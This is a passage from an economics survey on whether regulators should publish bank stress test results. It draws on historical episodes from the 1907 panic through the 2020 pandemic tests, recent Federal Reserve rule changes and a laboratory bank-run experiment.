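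Regulators can also fix the scenario in advance, as with the American rule that makes the imagined rise in unemployment larger when actual unemployment is low. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, accepts that this kind of adjustment is sensible and notes that the Federal Reserve adopted it after public consultation. Under such a rule, the test can become milder in a recession without leading banks to think that the regulator has become more lenient. This should weaken the reputational motive that Shapiro and Zeng describe, although the regulator still has discretion over the models and what it does with the results.

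Shapiro and Zeng also consider a regulator that can announce how often it will pass bad loans and keep to it. Even this regulator may choose a soft test if it wants more lending, or a tough one if it wants less risk. But the bank's expectations alone can no longer trap it in an outcome worse than accurate grading.

Rules fixed in advance are also easier for banks to exploit. Leitner and Williams find that revealing some of the regulator's model can still be worthwhile if, for example, capital shortfalls are not very costly. Shortfalls are usually more costly in a crisis, so the case for publishing the model may be weakest when investors most want proof that the regulator has not softened it. A regulator could partly resolve this conflict by publishing the scenario but keeping the model secret.

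A regulator may also be too credible. In Pereira's model, the regulator incurs a penalty for biasing its results, and the larger the penalty, the more investors believe what it publishes. Biasing the aggregate figures can prevent some bank failures if investors trust the regulator enough. Someone designing the institution in advance would therefore choose a penalty that discourages bias without ruling it out. That conclusion depends on the designer setting the penalty correctly, since investors will ignore reassurance from a regulator if the penalty is too small.

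## Publishing and hiding bank information in crises before stress tests

American bankers and officials had to decide what to publish about weak banks long before regulators ran stress tests. They hid the information in some panics and released it in others, so the historical record offers rough evidence of how depositors respond.

### The New York clearing house

The New York clearing house was an association through which the city's banks settled cheques with one another. It normally published weekly figures for each member. In the worst panics before the Federal Reserve existed, including those of 1873 and 1907, it stopped publishing figures for individual banks until the panic had passed.

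The clearing house also supplied emergency credit. A member short of cash could pledge loans and securities in return for loan certificates, which the other members accepted in place of cash. For example, a bank that pledged loans worth $1 million and received $750,000 of certificates could use them to settle debts to other members and keep its cash for depositors. If the bank failed and its collateral fell short, all the members shared the loss.

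The economists Gary Gorton and Ellis Tallman argue that this joint liability turned the members into something like a single bank. Depositors no longer needed to know which members were weak, because the strong members were also liable for the certificates. They still needed to know whether the association as a whole could pay, and they could get some idea from the price of cheques the banks had certified. These traded at a discount to cash while banks were refusing to pay it out, and the discount shrank as confidence returned. Gorton and Ordoñez's theory of secret lending similarly relies on hiding the borrowing banks' names while making the average bank sounder.

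The clearing house kept its members' condition secret from depositors but investigated it closely. In a reply to Gorton and Tallman, the Cato Institute points out that clearing houses took great care to confirm that a bank was solvent before lending to it, and never rescued an insolvent one. Members had good reason to check because they would bear the losses from any mistake. The episode is therefore poor support for a regulator who wants to stay silent without inspecting banks or offering them money. It is also impossible to tell how much the secrecy contributed, because the banks limited withdrawals, shared their liabilities and hid their figures at about the same time, and no similar group of New York banks received the credit without the secrecy.

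### Naming the banks that borrowed

During the Great Depression, a rescue programme for banks began in secret but became public partway through. The federal government created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in early 1932 to lend to struggling banks. The economist James Butkiewicz explains that there was no federal deposit insurance, and people whose bank failed lost some or all of their money.

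*Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (Vossmeyer, 2016) describes how the borrowers' names became public. The Corporation opened on February 2, 1932, and at first kept the names confidential. On July 21 the House of Representatives amended the law to require lists of borrowers, and on August 22 the *New York Times* printed the first list, which covered loans authorised in the last eleven days of July. Later lists added all loans from August to December and loans above $100,000 from the months before.

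In *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, Anbil (2018) found that depositors withdrew more money from banks on the lists than from banks left off them. Vossmeyer, citing a 2015 draft of Anbil's work, reports that the ratio of deposits to assets fell by 5 to 7 percent at the named banks.

A gap of this kind does not measure how much money the banking system lost. Suppose a group of named banks and a group of unnamed banks each hold $100 million of deposits, and publication leads depositors to take $6 million out of the named banks. If they keep it as cash, the gap and the system's loss are both $6 million. If they move it to the unnamed banks, the gap is $12 million but the system has lost nothing. Publication could still do harm in the second case by forcing the named banks to sell assets quickly, but it would not have caused a general run.

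Being on the list was partly a good sign, because the Corporation based its decisions on whether a bank was solvent. Vossmeyer studied all 1,794 banks operating in Alabama, Arkansas, Michigan, Mississippi and Tennessee in 1932. Of these, 908 applied and the Corporation approved 800, or 88 percent of applicants. With so many approved, depositors could learn little from an approval, but they could learn from the application that the bank had needed help. The Corporation never published the names of the banks it rejected.

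The partial lists may have done more damage than a complete one would have. About 45 percent of the banks in Vossmeyer's sample received loans, but the public could not tell from the early lists how common borrowing was. The newspaper's initial reports named only 192 of the 800 borrowers. An earlier version of Anbil's article, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), found that the stigma faded for the first banks named after later lists named others. Both versions nevertheless conclude that an emergency lender would limit stigma better by never revealing its borrowers.

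Publication also discouraged banks from asking for help. Vossmeyer counted the requests that banks in the five states sent to the Corporation, including requests to renew loans.

| Period | All requests per day | Requests per day from new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first published list | 4.71 | 3.45 |
| After the list, before federal deposit insurance | 4.03 | 0.60 |
| After federal deposit insurance | 4.65 | 1.23 |

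Banks that had already borrowed kept applying, while requests from new applicants fell by more than four-fifths. The Corporation had not become more likely to reject applicants, so fear of rejection does not explain the fall. In Vossmeyer's preferred statistical model, the drop began when the newspaper published its list in August, and the House's decision a month earlier had little clear effect. This suggests that banks feared publicity more than a legal requirement to report.

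Stigma probably does not explain the whole decline. Roughly 700 of the 1,794 banks had applied before the first list appeared, so only about three-fifths had yet to apply. The banks that needed money most urgently had probably applied first. The second period in the table also includes the bank holiday of March 1933 and the large-scale rescue that followed.

The list became a more accurate sign of weakness because banks tried to stay off it. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019), in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, found that after the leak only weaker banks, with smaller reserves of liquid assets, borrowed from the Corporation. Stronger banks went to another lender that kept its borrowers' names confidential. Depositors then had more reason to suspect a bank that borrowed from the Corporation, which gave strong banks even more reason to avoid it. A regulator who publishes borrowers'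 names therefore cannot assume that the same banks will borrow afterwards. Banks cannot avoid a compulsory stress test in this way, which weakens the comparison between the two kinds of disclosure.

Vossmeyer also found that by January 1935, the banks named in the newspaper were making somewhat fewer loans per dollar the Corporation had approved than unnamed borrowers were. The two groups had similar financial ratios, but the named banks were older, averaging 35 years against 29, and had more ties to banks elsewhere. These differences arose partly because some of the lists covered only large loans. Vossmeyer compared statistical models to check that the apparent effect of stigma did not simply reflect these differences, but the newspaper did not choose its names at random.

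Vossmeyer reports, however, that a 2001 study by Mason found positive effects from publication among banks belonging to the Federal Reserve. Members were often healthier than other banks and could borrow confidentially from the Federal Reserve, whereas 81 percent of the banks in Vossmeyer's sample were not members. The results may differ because depositors were less alarmed to see a member bank's name, but this is a guess.

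Confidentiality does not always persuade banks to borrow, either. Vossmeyer cites an estimate by Armantier and colleagues that banks in the 2007–2008 crisis were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more in interest to avoid the stigma of borrowing from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for emergency loans. The Federal Reserve was then trying to keep borrowers' names secret, and the news company Bloomberg went to court to obtain them. A bank has a reason not to borrow if it expects its name to come out eventually, even while the lender keeps it secret.

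### Reopening the banks in March 1933

The lists drew attention to banks that had needed help, but in March 1933 the government drew attention to those it considered safe. A panic that winter had drained more than 20 percent of deposits from the financial system, and President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country from March 6. An emergency law passed three days later let the Treasury license banks to reopen.

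According to *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023), officials then sorted the banks into those that were safe, those that could reopen after reorganisation or with new capital, and those that had to close for good. On March 12 Roosevelt explained the plan in a radio address and promised that only sound banks would reopen. Licensed banks in the twelve cities with Federal Reserve Banks could open the next day, those in some 250 other cities with clearing houses on March 14, and the rest from March 15.

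Of the 16,790 commercial banks in business when the holiday began, 11,793 had fully reopened by the end of the month. Another 1,685 had reopened with restrictions. In Massachusetts, restricted banks at first had to limit withdrawals to $10, for food, fuel and medicine. About 4,000 banks eventually closed permanently or needed substantial new capital before they could reopen.

The officials in charge of national banks, which held federal charters, had no time for new examinations, so they based this test on recent examination reports. They also wanted every community to have some banking service, which gave them a reason to pass weak banks in places with few alternatives. Jesse Jones, who ran the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, later admitted that a great many unsound banks had resumed business, and some closed again within weeks. Dighe, in a history of the review, thinks the assessments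 were probably flawed, given the shortage of time and data, but argues that the process still had to convince the public that the reopened banks were safe.

The officials' decisions contained information that depositors could not get elsewhere. Jaremski and colleagues tried to predict which banks would fully reopen in March from their balance sheets, location and other characteristics. Their fullest model was correct about 77 percent of the time, compared with about 69 percent for guessing that every bank reopened. Its misses reflected both regulators' mistakes and their private knowledge. Every version of the model predicted an early reopening for the Harriman National Bank in New York, which had been large and liquid in 1932. Regulators kept it closed, and a court convicted its president of fraud in 1934.

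The public reacted quickly to the reopening. Between March 4 and March 15, people returned $370 million in gold coin and gold certificates to the banks, more than they had withdrawn earlier that year. They returned another $260 million in the second half of the month. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, was 15.34 percent higher on March 15 than on March 3, the last trading day before the holiday. It had nearly doubled by the end of June.

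Federal deposit insurance cannot easily explain the recovery in March. Roosevelt had publicly rejected a general guarantee on March 8, Congress created the insurance in June, and coverage began in January 1934. But the government was offering other support. Francis Awalt, the acting head of the agency that supervised national banks, first estimated that only about 2,500 of them had enough funds to reopen and meet every demand for cash. He raised his estimate to about 5,300 after accounting for the emergency law's provisions for lending to banks, so more than half of these banks depended on access to new cash. The law also allowed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation to put capital into banks by buying their shares.

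The holiday combined a public test with a fiscal backstop, and Schuermann considers both necessary in a crisis. Because the two came together, nobody can tell how much the announcements and the money each influenced depositors. The jump in share prices is especially hard to interpret because investors were also reassessing inflation and the future of the gold standard during Roosevelt's first days in office.

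Jaremski and colleagues found that banks that reopened rapidly received more deposits than those that reopened a few weeks later, even though Roosevelt had told listeners that banks opening on later days would be in "exactly the same status". The speed of reopening influenced deposits much more than the balance-sheet ratios that careful depositors could check. The disadvantage of reopening late lasted through the decade.

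Some depositors probably gave a hurried official judgement more weight than it deserved, which is one of the dangers Goldstein and Sapra list. But they had little other information. Published balance sheets left out a bank's income, the quality of its managers and the losses it expected on its loans. If a strong bank reopened late because an examiner made a mistake, its depositors could not easily find out.

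The movement of deposits did not noticeably affect local economies. Jaremski and colleagues used county figures on retail and wholesale sales, manufacturing and high-income taxpayers, and found no relationship between early reopenings and the pace of recovery from 1933 to 1935 or from 1933 to 1939. They infer that governments may not need to treat all banks alike in a crisis to avoid stigma. This is evidence against the fear that naming weaker banks must slow the recovery, but it comes from a case in which the government had already closed the worst banks and was working to keep loans and payments flowing.

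Later crises offer few chances to check the result. Jaremski and colleagues point out that officials who fear stigma design rescues that prevent it, as American officials did in 2008, so nobody learns how much harm it would have done.

### Hiding balance sheets after the holiday

New York provides a closer comparison. After the holiday, the state's regulators stopped publishing the balance sheets of state-chartered banks for two years, while the federal regulator continued to publish those of national banks. Anderson and Copeland (2019), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, found that the state banks lost significantly less in deposits than the national banks in 1933.

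Unlike the clearing house's secrecy, this secrecy applied to state banks but not to national banks in the same state and year, so the two groups can be compared. However, they had different regulators and may have attracted different customers. Some depositors may also have moved money from national banks to state banks, in which case the comparison would exaggerate how much secrecy helped the banking system as a whole.

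The result is consistent with the public's response to the reopenings, because the state's regulators hid the balance sheets only after officials had decided which banks could open. Depositors at a reopened state bank knew it had passed but could not look up its latest figures. This resembles the pass-fail test in Inostroza and Pavan's model, where publishing details along with the grade can do harm. The result therefore supports withholding the details more strongly than it supports withholding the grade.

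The difference between the two groups disappeared in 1934, after federal deposit insurance began. Insured depositors had much less reason to care what a balance sheet showed. But coverage was initially limited to $2,500, so wealthy people and large firms still had money at risk.

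## Official stress tests in two crises

The officials who reopened American banks in March 1933 relied on old examination reports and announced only which banks could open. In 2009 American regulators spent more than two months testing the 19 largest banks and then published each one's projected losses.

### The American test of 2009

The 19 banks held two-thirds of the American banking system's assets and more than half of its loans. Regulators tested them against two scenarios. The milder one followed economists' forecasts at the time. In the harsher one, house prices fell by 22 percent in 2009 and another 7 percent in 2010, and unemployment averaged 8.9 percent in the first year and 10.3 percent in the second. Actual unemployment averaged 9.3 percent in 2009, higher than in the harsher scenario.

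The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimates that the banks would lose 9.1 percent of their loans over two years, a higher rate than American commercial banks suffered in the Great Depression. It projects total losses of $599 billion, of which income and reserves would absorb $363 billion.

Each bank had to end 2010 with a capital ratio of at least 6 percent and a common equity ratio of at least 4 percent. Ten banks fell short by a combined $185 billion. Nearly all had enough total capital but held too much of it as preferred shares and similar instruments, which absorb losses less reliably than common equity.

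By the time regulators published the results on May 7, the ten banks had closed $110 billion of the gap by selling businesses, exchanging preferred shares for common ones and earning more than the scenario assumed. Citigroup accounted for $87 billion of this. The remaining shortfall was $75 billion.

| Bank | Projected losses ($ billion) | Share of loans lost | Shortfall at end of 2008 ($ billion) | Shortfall in May 2009 ($ billion) |
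|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 136.6 | 10.0% | 46.5 | 33.9 |
| Citigroup | 104.7 | 10.9% | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 97.4 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Wells Fargo | 86.1 | 8.8% | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 9.2 | 6.6% | 6.7 | 11.5 |

Regulators published how much capital each of the 19 banks needed, along with its projected losses in eight categories and loss rates on five kinds of loan. Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase had the same projected loss rate on loans, but Bank of America needed $34 billion in capital while JPMorgan needed none. Two weeks before releasing the results, regulators had published a paper explaining their methods, so outsiders could check whether the results were plausible.

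American supervisors normally keep their findings from bank examinations confidential. The Federal Reserve said it was departing from this practice because clearer information would do more to reduce uncertainty and restore confidence. Geithner (2009), in *Statement from Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner Regarding the Treasury Capital Assistance Program*, likewise said the results would let individuals and markets judge the strength of the banking system.

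Regulators released the results along with rules for fixing any capital shortfall. A bank that fell short had 30 days to write a plan and until early November to carry it out. If it could not find private investors, it could apply to the Treasury for capital that would convert into common equity when needed. Nine of the ten banks met their targets without new government money, all except GMAC, a car-finance company that had become a bank.

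### More detail but little severity in Europe

Europe's first coordinated test came a few months later, when the Committee of European Banking Supervisors tested 22 large cross-border banks. In October 2009 it published only aggregate results. It projected losses of almost €400 billion over two years and reported that no bank's capital ratio would fall below 6 percent. Investors could not tell how far above 6 percent each bank would be.

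In July 2010 the same committee published results for each of 91 banks, which together held about 65 percent of European banking assets. It also published the banks' holdings of government bonds. Seven banks failed to keep a capital ratio of 6 percent, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion.

The committee projected losses of about €566 billion, so the shortfall was 0.6 percent of that amount. In the American test, the shortfall was 31 percent of projected losses before the banks' latest capital measures and 12 percent after them. A small shortfall alone doesn't prove that a test was lenient, because the banks might have had more capital or higher income. But the European test applied losses only to government bonds that banks held for trading. Banks held most of their government bonds outside their trading portfolios, and those were the bonds investors were worried about.

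The European Banking Authority, which replaced the committee, tested 90 banks in 2011. It used a narrower definition of capital, with a pass mark of 5 percent, and published more than 3,000 figures for each bank. Eight banks fell short by a total of €2.5 billion. The scenario still did not include a default by any European government. That December the authority asked banks to reach 9 percent after valuing their government bonds at market prices, and found a shortfall of about €115 billion. Much of the difference came from the higher target, so comparing the two shortfalls makes the earlier test look more lenient than it was.

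| Test | Banks | Published for each bank | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2009 | 19 | Losses by type, income and capital needs | $185 billion, reduced to $75 billion |
| Europe, October 2009 | 22 | Nothing | None |
| Europe, July 2010 | 91 | Main results and government bonds | €3.5 billion |
| Europe, July 2011 | 90 | More than 3,000 figures | €2.5 billion |

European regulators disclosed much more as the crisis went on, but their tests continued to find that banks needed to raise very little capital. Detailed figures can partly make up for a lenient scenario because outsiders can run a harsher one themselves. Suppose a bank has capital of 8 and government bonds of 15, and the official test assumes no loss on the bonds. An analyst who expects the bonds to lose 40 percent of their value can subtract 6 from the bank's capital, which leaves 2. But the regulator has not told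 the bank to raise capital, so its creditors learn about the weakness but not how the bank will repair it.

Judge (2020), in *Stress Testing During Times of War*, attributes the mild results of 2010 to European regulators' lack of authority to carry out a large recapitalisation. An accurate test could have set off a crisis that they could not contain. Investors knew this, so they had reason to doubt good results. On Judge's account, American regulators could risk finding bad news because Congress had already provided money to deal with it.

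### The Federal Reserve's two tests in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States just after the Federal Reserve had chosen its stress test scenario for 2020, in which unemployment rose by 6.5 percentage points to 10 percent. Actual unemployment in April was 14.7 percent, higher than in the scenario.

The Federal Reserve went ahead anyway and published the results for each bank in June. In this test the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.0 to 9.9 percent. The Federal Reserve would also use the results to set each bank's stress capital buffer, under a rule it had adopted in March. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stress Testing During a Pandemic*, also by Judge, suggests that this link may have made the Federal Reserve feel less free to change the scenario.

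The Federal Reserve added what it called a sensitivity analysis, based on three possible paths for the economy. In the V-shaped path, output recovered quickly. In the U-shaped path, the downturn lasted longer, and in the W-shaped path, a second shock interrupted the recovery. Across the three paths, unemployment peaked at 15.6 to 19.5 percent, loan losses ranged from $560 billion to $700 billion, and the banks' combined capital ratio fell to between 7.7 and 9.5 percent.

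The Federal Reserve published only totals for this analysis. It reported that most banks would stay well capitalised in the two slower recoveries but that several would approach the minimum, without naming them. If "several" meant 4 of 34 banks, a creditor who could not tell the banks apart would see a 12 percent chance that her own was among them. With the names, creditors of 30 banks could have stopped worrying, while creditors of the other four would have had a strong reason to withdraw their money.

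Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, defended the decision to publish only totals, saying the extra analysis was much less rigorous than a full test. This is a reasonable objection to naming banks, since an error could start a run on a sound one. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, neither the Federal Reserve nor the Treasury could recapitalise banks, a power the Treasury had in 2009. Judge nevertheless worried that creditors would wonder what the Federal Reserve was hiding and that publishing only totals would make banks more fragile.

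In response to the pandemic analysis, the Federal Reserve stopped all large banks from buying back shares in the third quarter and capped their dividends. Because it treated these banks alike, creditors could not infer a bank's condition from its restrictions.

In September the Federal Reserve announced a second full test with two new scenarios and promised to publish each bank's results by the end of the year. Unemployment peaked at 12.5 percent in one scenario and 11 percent in the other, where it came down more slowly. The first scenario added about four points to August's actual rate of 8.4 percent. This was a smaller rise than the 6.5 points in February's scenario, but it led to a higher peak because the economy was already weak.

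The results came out on December 18. In the test, the 33 banks together lost more than $600 billion and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.2 to 9.6 percent, but every bank stayed above the minimum. The Federal Reserve then relaxed its restrictions to allow some buybacks but kept payouts below recent income. Zryumov uses a model of sequential testing to defend the decision to test twice.

Within six months, the Federal Reserve went from withholding individual banks' pandemic results to publishing them. By December it had better data, and the economy had partly recovered. Investors might have suspected that it was publishing because the news was good, but it had promised to publish before it knew the results. None of the large banks suffered a run between June and December, so the totals did not cause the harm that Judge feared. This is limited evidence for publishing totals, because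 governments and central banks were supporting borrowers and markets on an enormous scale.

### Postponement in Europe and Britain

On March 12, 2020, before the Federal Reserve had published any results that year, the European Banking Authority postponed its stress test so that banks could concentrate on keeping their operations going. It ran the test in 2021. In June and December 2020, it published actual balance-sheet data for more than 120 individual banks. The June figures were from the end of 2019, so they showed each bank's position before the pandemic but not how the pandemic might affect it.

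The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, analyzed the pandemic's effect on 86 banks and published the aggregate results in July. Their average capital ratio fell from 14.5 to 12.6 percent in the scenario the ECB considered most likely and to 8.8 percent in a severe one. As in the United States, some banks would have needed to act to stay above their requirements in the severe scenario, and the supervisor did not name them.

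The Bank of England cancelled its 2020 test of eight major lenders on March 20 so that the lenders could focus on households and businesses. Its own staff later estimated losses and, in August, how bad the recession would have to be to reduce banks' capital as much as the 2019 test had. Banks would have to suffer about £120 billion of credit losses, which would require the economy to lose about twice as much output as the Bank expected and unemployment to rise to around 15 percent.

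This is a reverse stress test, which starts with the damage and works out what recession would cause it, rather than the other way round. In 2020 this meant the Bank did not have to choose a scenario that might be out of date within weeks. Investors could compare the resulting recession with their own forecasts, but the result did not show which of the eight lenders would run short first.

There were also practical reasons to postpone. In the European test, banks do most of the calculations themselves under common rules, so a delay could free their staff. The Federal Reserve runs its own models on data that banks submit, so it had less to gain from a delay. Results from a scenario chosen in March could also have been badly wrong by June. Where a test sets capital requirements, a harsh result at the start of a recession may lead banks to cut lending when businesses need it.

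In March, European and British supervisors pressed banks generally to stop paying dividends in order to conserve capital, without first using a stress test to separate strong banks from weak ones. Judge criticised the Federal Reserve for failing to do the same. A general halt protects weak banks without revealing which they are, but it also penalises the shareholders of strong banks and does not show whether the banks' remaining capital is enough.

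### Judge's case for testing during a crisis

Judge argues that stress tests become more important when the financial system is in distress, partly because regulators then know better what to test. In calm times they have to guess which shock will come, and few had prepared for a pandemic. An early sign of trouble, such as a wave of company bankruptcies, would give them a reason to test how banks would cope with further losses on loans to heavily indebted companies.

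For the same reason, regulators need a new scenario once a crisis begins. Judge thought the Federal Reserve was right to continue testing in 2020 and to add the three recovery paths, but wrong to leave the main scenario unchanged and not to fully test each bank on the new paths. The second test, in December, addressed much of this criticism, but it came nine months into the pandemic.

Testing may also force regulators to admit that a problem exists. Judge gives the example of Japan, where banks were slow to recognise bad loans after the economy slumped in the early 1990s. The government put money into specialised housing lenders in 1995 and 1996 and much more into banks in 1998, but kept relying on the banks' own optimistic accounts of their loans. In the early 2000s, supervisors finally made their own, more pessimistic estimates and forced the banks to deal with the losses, and a recovery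 followed.

Japan's experience suggests that public money without reliable information may achieve little. It can't show what reliable information would have achieved alone, because supervisors produced that information while also forcing banks to restructure or otherwise deal with their loans. Judge accepts that the American test of 2009 has the same problem, since it both informed investors and made banks raise capital.

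She also says that publishing results helps only if they tell investors something they don't know and investors believe them. In 2009, investors had a fairly good idea of which banks were short of capital but not of how much those banks needed. A crisis often damages supervisors' reputations, so they may need to release enough detail for outsiders to check their work.

Her main condition is that regulators can deal with any bad news. But a legislature may not provide money until it knows how large the losses are, and regulators may not look for the losses until they have the money. Testing in secret is not a reliable solution, because regulators need information from many firms, and investors may notice the requests.

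Judge proposes giving the finance ministry standing authority to guarantee any debts in the financial system for up to two years. During that time, regulators would investigate the losses and report to the legislature, which would decide which banks to recapitalise and on what terms. Suppose a bank owes its creditors 100 and its assets might be worth 105 or only 90. The creditors may withdraw their money as soon as they hear about a test, but with a guarantee they can wait while the regulator values the assets. If the assets are worth 90, the legislature has to decide how to deal with a known shortfall of 10.

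Even if the guarantee prevents the run, creditors who expect it will lend to risky banks too cheaply, and taxpayers may bear the loss of 10 in the example. Judge acknowledges this danger and the risk of giving so much power to a minister who answers to the president. She thinks the benefits may still outweigh them, since governments that know little about banks' losses tend to support more banks than necessary.

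A guarantee also changes who needs the test results. Creditors who are certain of repayment have little reason to care which banks are weak, so naming the weak ones is less likely to start a run but also does less to reassure creditors. The results remain useful to shareholders, investors considering providing new capital, and the legislature, and they matter to creditors again as the guarantee nears its end.

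### Proposals to publish more in a crisis

Judge doubts that a regulator can easily change its disclosure policy, and she does not recommend a particular schedule for good and bad times. But she argues that if a regulator does change its policy, it should publish more as distrust increases, because investors then become too pessimistic about what they don't know.

A more definite proposal comes from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research organisation whose members come largely from finance, business, law and universities. Its *Capital Study Report* (2014) recommends that regulators publish only totals in normal times and add each bank's results in a crisis, when confidence in particular banks matters more. This is similar to the policy in Bouvard and colleagues' model.

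In normal times, the committee wants banks themselves to publish more about their assets, funding, interest-rate risk, credit risk and main businesses. Investors would then judge the banks without relying on the regulator's verdict, whereas in some of the models the regulator's silence leaves them ignorant about individual banks. If investors could tell strong banks from weak ones from these disclosures, withholding the official results would do little to preserve the insurance between banks that Goldstein and Leitner describe.

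The committee also wants banks to issue a minimum amount of junior debt, whose holders lose money before other creditors. If the interest rate on that debt rose above a set limit, the regulator would have to test the bank at once. This could conflict with publishing only totals in normal times. Investors can see the interest rate, so they would know which bank was being tested, and a total covering only that bank would reveal its result. The regulator would have to either publish the result or leave investors to guess it.

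Schuermann took a similar view in *Stress Testing Banks*, a paper he wrote for the committee in 2012. He argued that detailed results can help restore trust during a crisis, and that once trust has returned, the case for publishing only totals may grow stronger. This would be hard to put into practice, because the regulator would have to decide when trust had returned. If it later went back to publishing each bank's results, investors could take the change as a warning, as they do in the version of Bouvard and colleagues' model where only the regulator knows the state of the system.

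Other arguments for disclosure apply in calm times too. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, argued in a March 2010 speech that publishing assumptions and methods exposes supervisors to useful outside criticism. Supervisors may need that criticism most before a crisis, while they still have time to correct a model.

### American rules since 2025

The Federal Reserve has not adopted the committee's proposal. It publishes each large bank's results every June, whatever the state of the economy. Its recent reforms concern what it reveals before the test.

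The Federal Reserve Board proposed in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) to publish full documentation of its models by May 15 each year, invite public comment, and publish the results by June 30. It argued that banks could plan their capital better and lend more if they understood the requirements. It also admitted that banks might use the information to rearrange their portfolios and lower their requirements without reducing their risks as much.

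The final rules of September 30, 2026 largely follow the proposals. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the board will start averaging two years' results in 2028, so that the average uses only models the public has had a chance to comment on. The board expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Banks with large trading businesses will face two versions of the sudden market shock, and the one that causes larger losses will count.

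Averaging will make a bank's buffer requirement rise more slowly in a recession and fall more slowly afterward. Suppose a bank's test results call for a buffer of 3 percent in a calm year, 5 percent in a recession and 3 percent again the year after. With averaging, the bank would need 4 percent after the recession test instead of 5, but it would still need 4 percent a year later instead of 3. The rule reduces the immediate pressure to cut lending but keeps the requirement higher during the recovery.

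Michael Barr, a member of the board and its former head of supervision, cast the only vote against the final rules. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, had already argued that asking for comments on the models would make the tests stagnate. He saw the decision to leave banks' buffers unchanged in 2026 as an early example of this, because those buffers reflected risks the banks had taken earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) describes his proposal to separate capital requirements from the test results instead.

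Ending the automatic link between a bank's test result and its capital requirement would also address Judge's suspicion about 2020. The Federal Reserve could then change the scenario during a crisis without changing how much capital every bank must hold. But banks would have less to lose from a bad result, and the regulator would need another way to make them act on it.

### Harsher scenarios in good times

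Rules make American stress test scenarios vary with the economy, but no rule does the same for disclosure. Besides its rule for unemployment, the Federal Reserve adopted one for house prices in 2019. It requires the ratio of house prices to household incomes to fall in the scenario by 25 percent or to its low point after the financial crisis, whichever is the larger fall. If the low point was 80 and the ratio is now 100, it has to fall by 25 percent, to 75. If a housing boom has taken the ratio to 130, it has to fall by 38 percent, to 80.

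The Federal Reserve wants scenarios that are severe and credible but do not make booms and recessions worse. It warns that a less flexible approach could raise capital requirements much more as the economy enters a recession and borrowers begin to default. It considered fixing each variable at the middle of its usual range, but concluded that such a scenario might not be credible when the financial system was vulnerable and might be too severe once a crisis had begun.

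A harsher scenario does not guarantee a harsher result, because the result also depends on banks' income, their loans and the models, which the rules for the scenario do not control. Unemployment was fairly low before the 2026 test, so the rule required a large rise. But *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the reform of 2020. Their capital ratio dropped by 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 in June 2020.

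Similarly, the Bank of England's policy since 2015 has been to make its main scenario more severe when risks are building up and less severe once they have materialised. A bank may then pass with the same capital in both periods, even though the economy has changed.

### Current practice in Europe and Britain

The European Banking Authority normally runs its test every two years. In August 2025 it published detailed results for 64 banks. The test had no pass mark, but supervisors use the results when they set each bank's capital guidance. The European Central Bank planned to publish only overall conclusions from its own 2026 exercise, in which banks work out what geopolitical events could seriously reduce their capital.

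The Bank of England has also moved to a full test of bank capital every two years. It published results for each of seven lenders in December 2025. In 2024, when its own staff estimated banks' losses using its own models, it published only totals.

None of these authorities has a published rule for naming more or fewer banks in bad times. The amount of detail they publish depends mainly on the kind of exercise. Regular capital tests produce results for each bank, while quicker or more experimental analyses usually produce totals. In a sudden crisis, regulators may cancel the regular tests and rely on the other analyses, as European and British authorities did in 2020. They then publish less about individual banks, though they have never adopted this as a policy, while the committee's proposal would have them publish more.

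The new American timetable could produce the same outcome. The Federal Reserve must give banks the final scenarios by February 15. If a shock arrived in March, as the pandemic did, the regular test would still use a hypothetical recession designed before the shock. The Federal Reserve would need an extra analysis to cover the new danger, and would again have to decide whether to name the weak banks.

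## Laboratory and statistical studies

In a real crisis, governments usually publish information about banks while also lending to them, guaranteeing their debts or making them raise capital, so it is hard to separate the effect of the information from the effects of the other measures. Economists can change the disclosure policy in a laboratory and leave everything else the same.

### A bank with two depositors

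Chakravarty, Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Should regulators always be transparent?*, had 304 students in Germany play a simple version of Diamond's bank run. Each bank has two depositors, who have put in 400 each and must choose whether to withdraw early or wait. If both wait, each receives the bank's long-term return, R. If either withdraws, the bank collapses with only 400 left. A depositor who withdraws alone gets all of it and her partner gets nothing, while two who withdraw together get 200 each.

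Some students faced a weak outlook, in which R was equally likely to be any multiple of 50 from 0 to 500. Others faced a strong outlook, in which R ranged from 300 to 800. Within each outlook, one group saw R before choosing, as if a regulator always published it, and another knew only the range. Each of the four groups had 72 to 80 students, who played 36 rounds with randomly changing partners.

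A selfish depositor has no reason to wait if R is below 400, because she can get 400 by withdrawing while her partner waits. The average return is 250 in the weak outlook and 550 in the strong one, so the two outlooks roughly match the bad and good times in Bouvard and colleagues' model. The table shows how often students withdrew, with the range of R in brackets. The last column assumes that every value of R comes up equally often.

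| Outlook | Silence | Disclosure, worst banks | Disclosure, middle banks | Disclosure, best banks | Disclosure, all banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 97% (0–200) | 86% (250–350) | 38% (400–500) | 78% |
| Strong | 30% | 77% (300–400) | 31% (450–500) | 14% (550–800) | 34% |

Disclosure reduced withdrawals by about 17 percentage points when the outlook was weak and increased them by about 4 points when it was strong. Both differences are statistically significant and in the direction Bouvard and colleagues predict.

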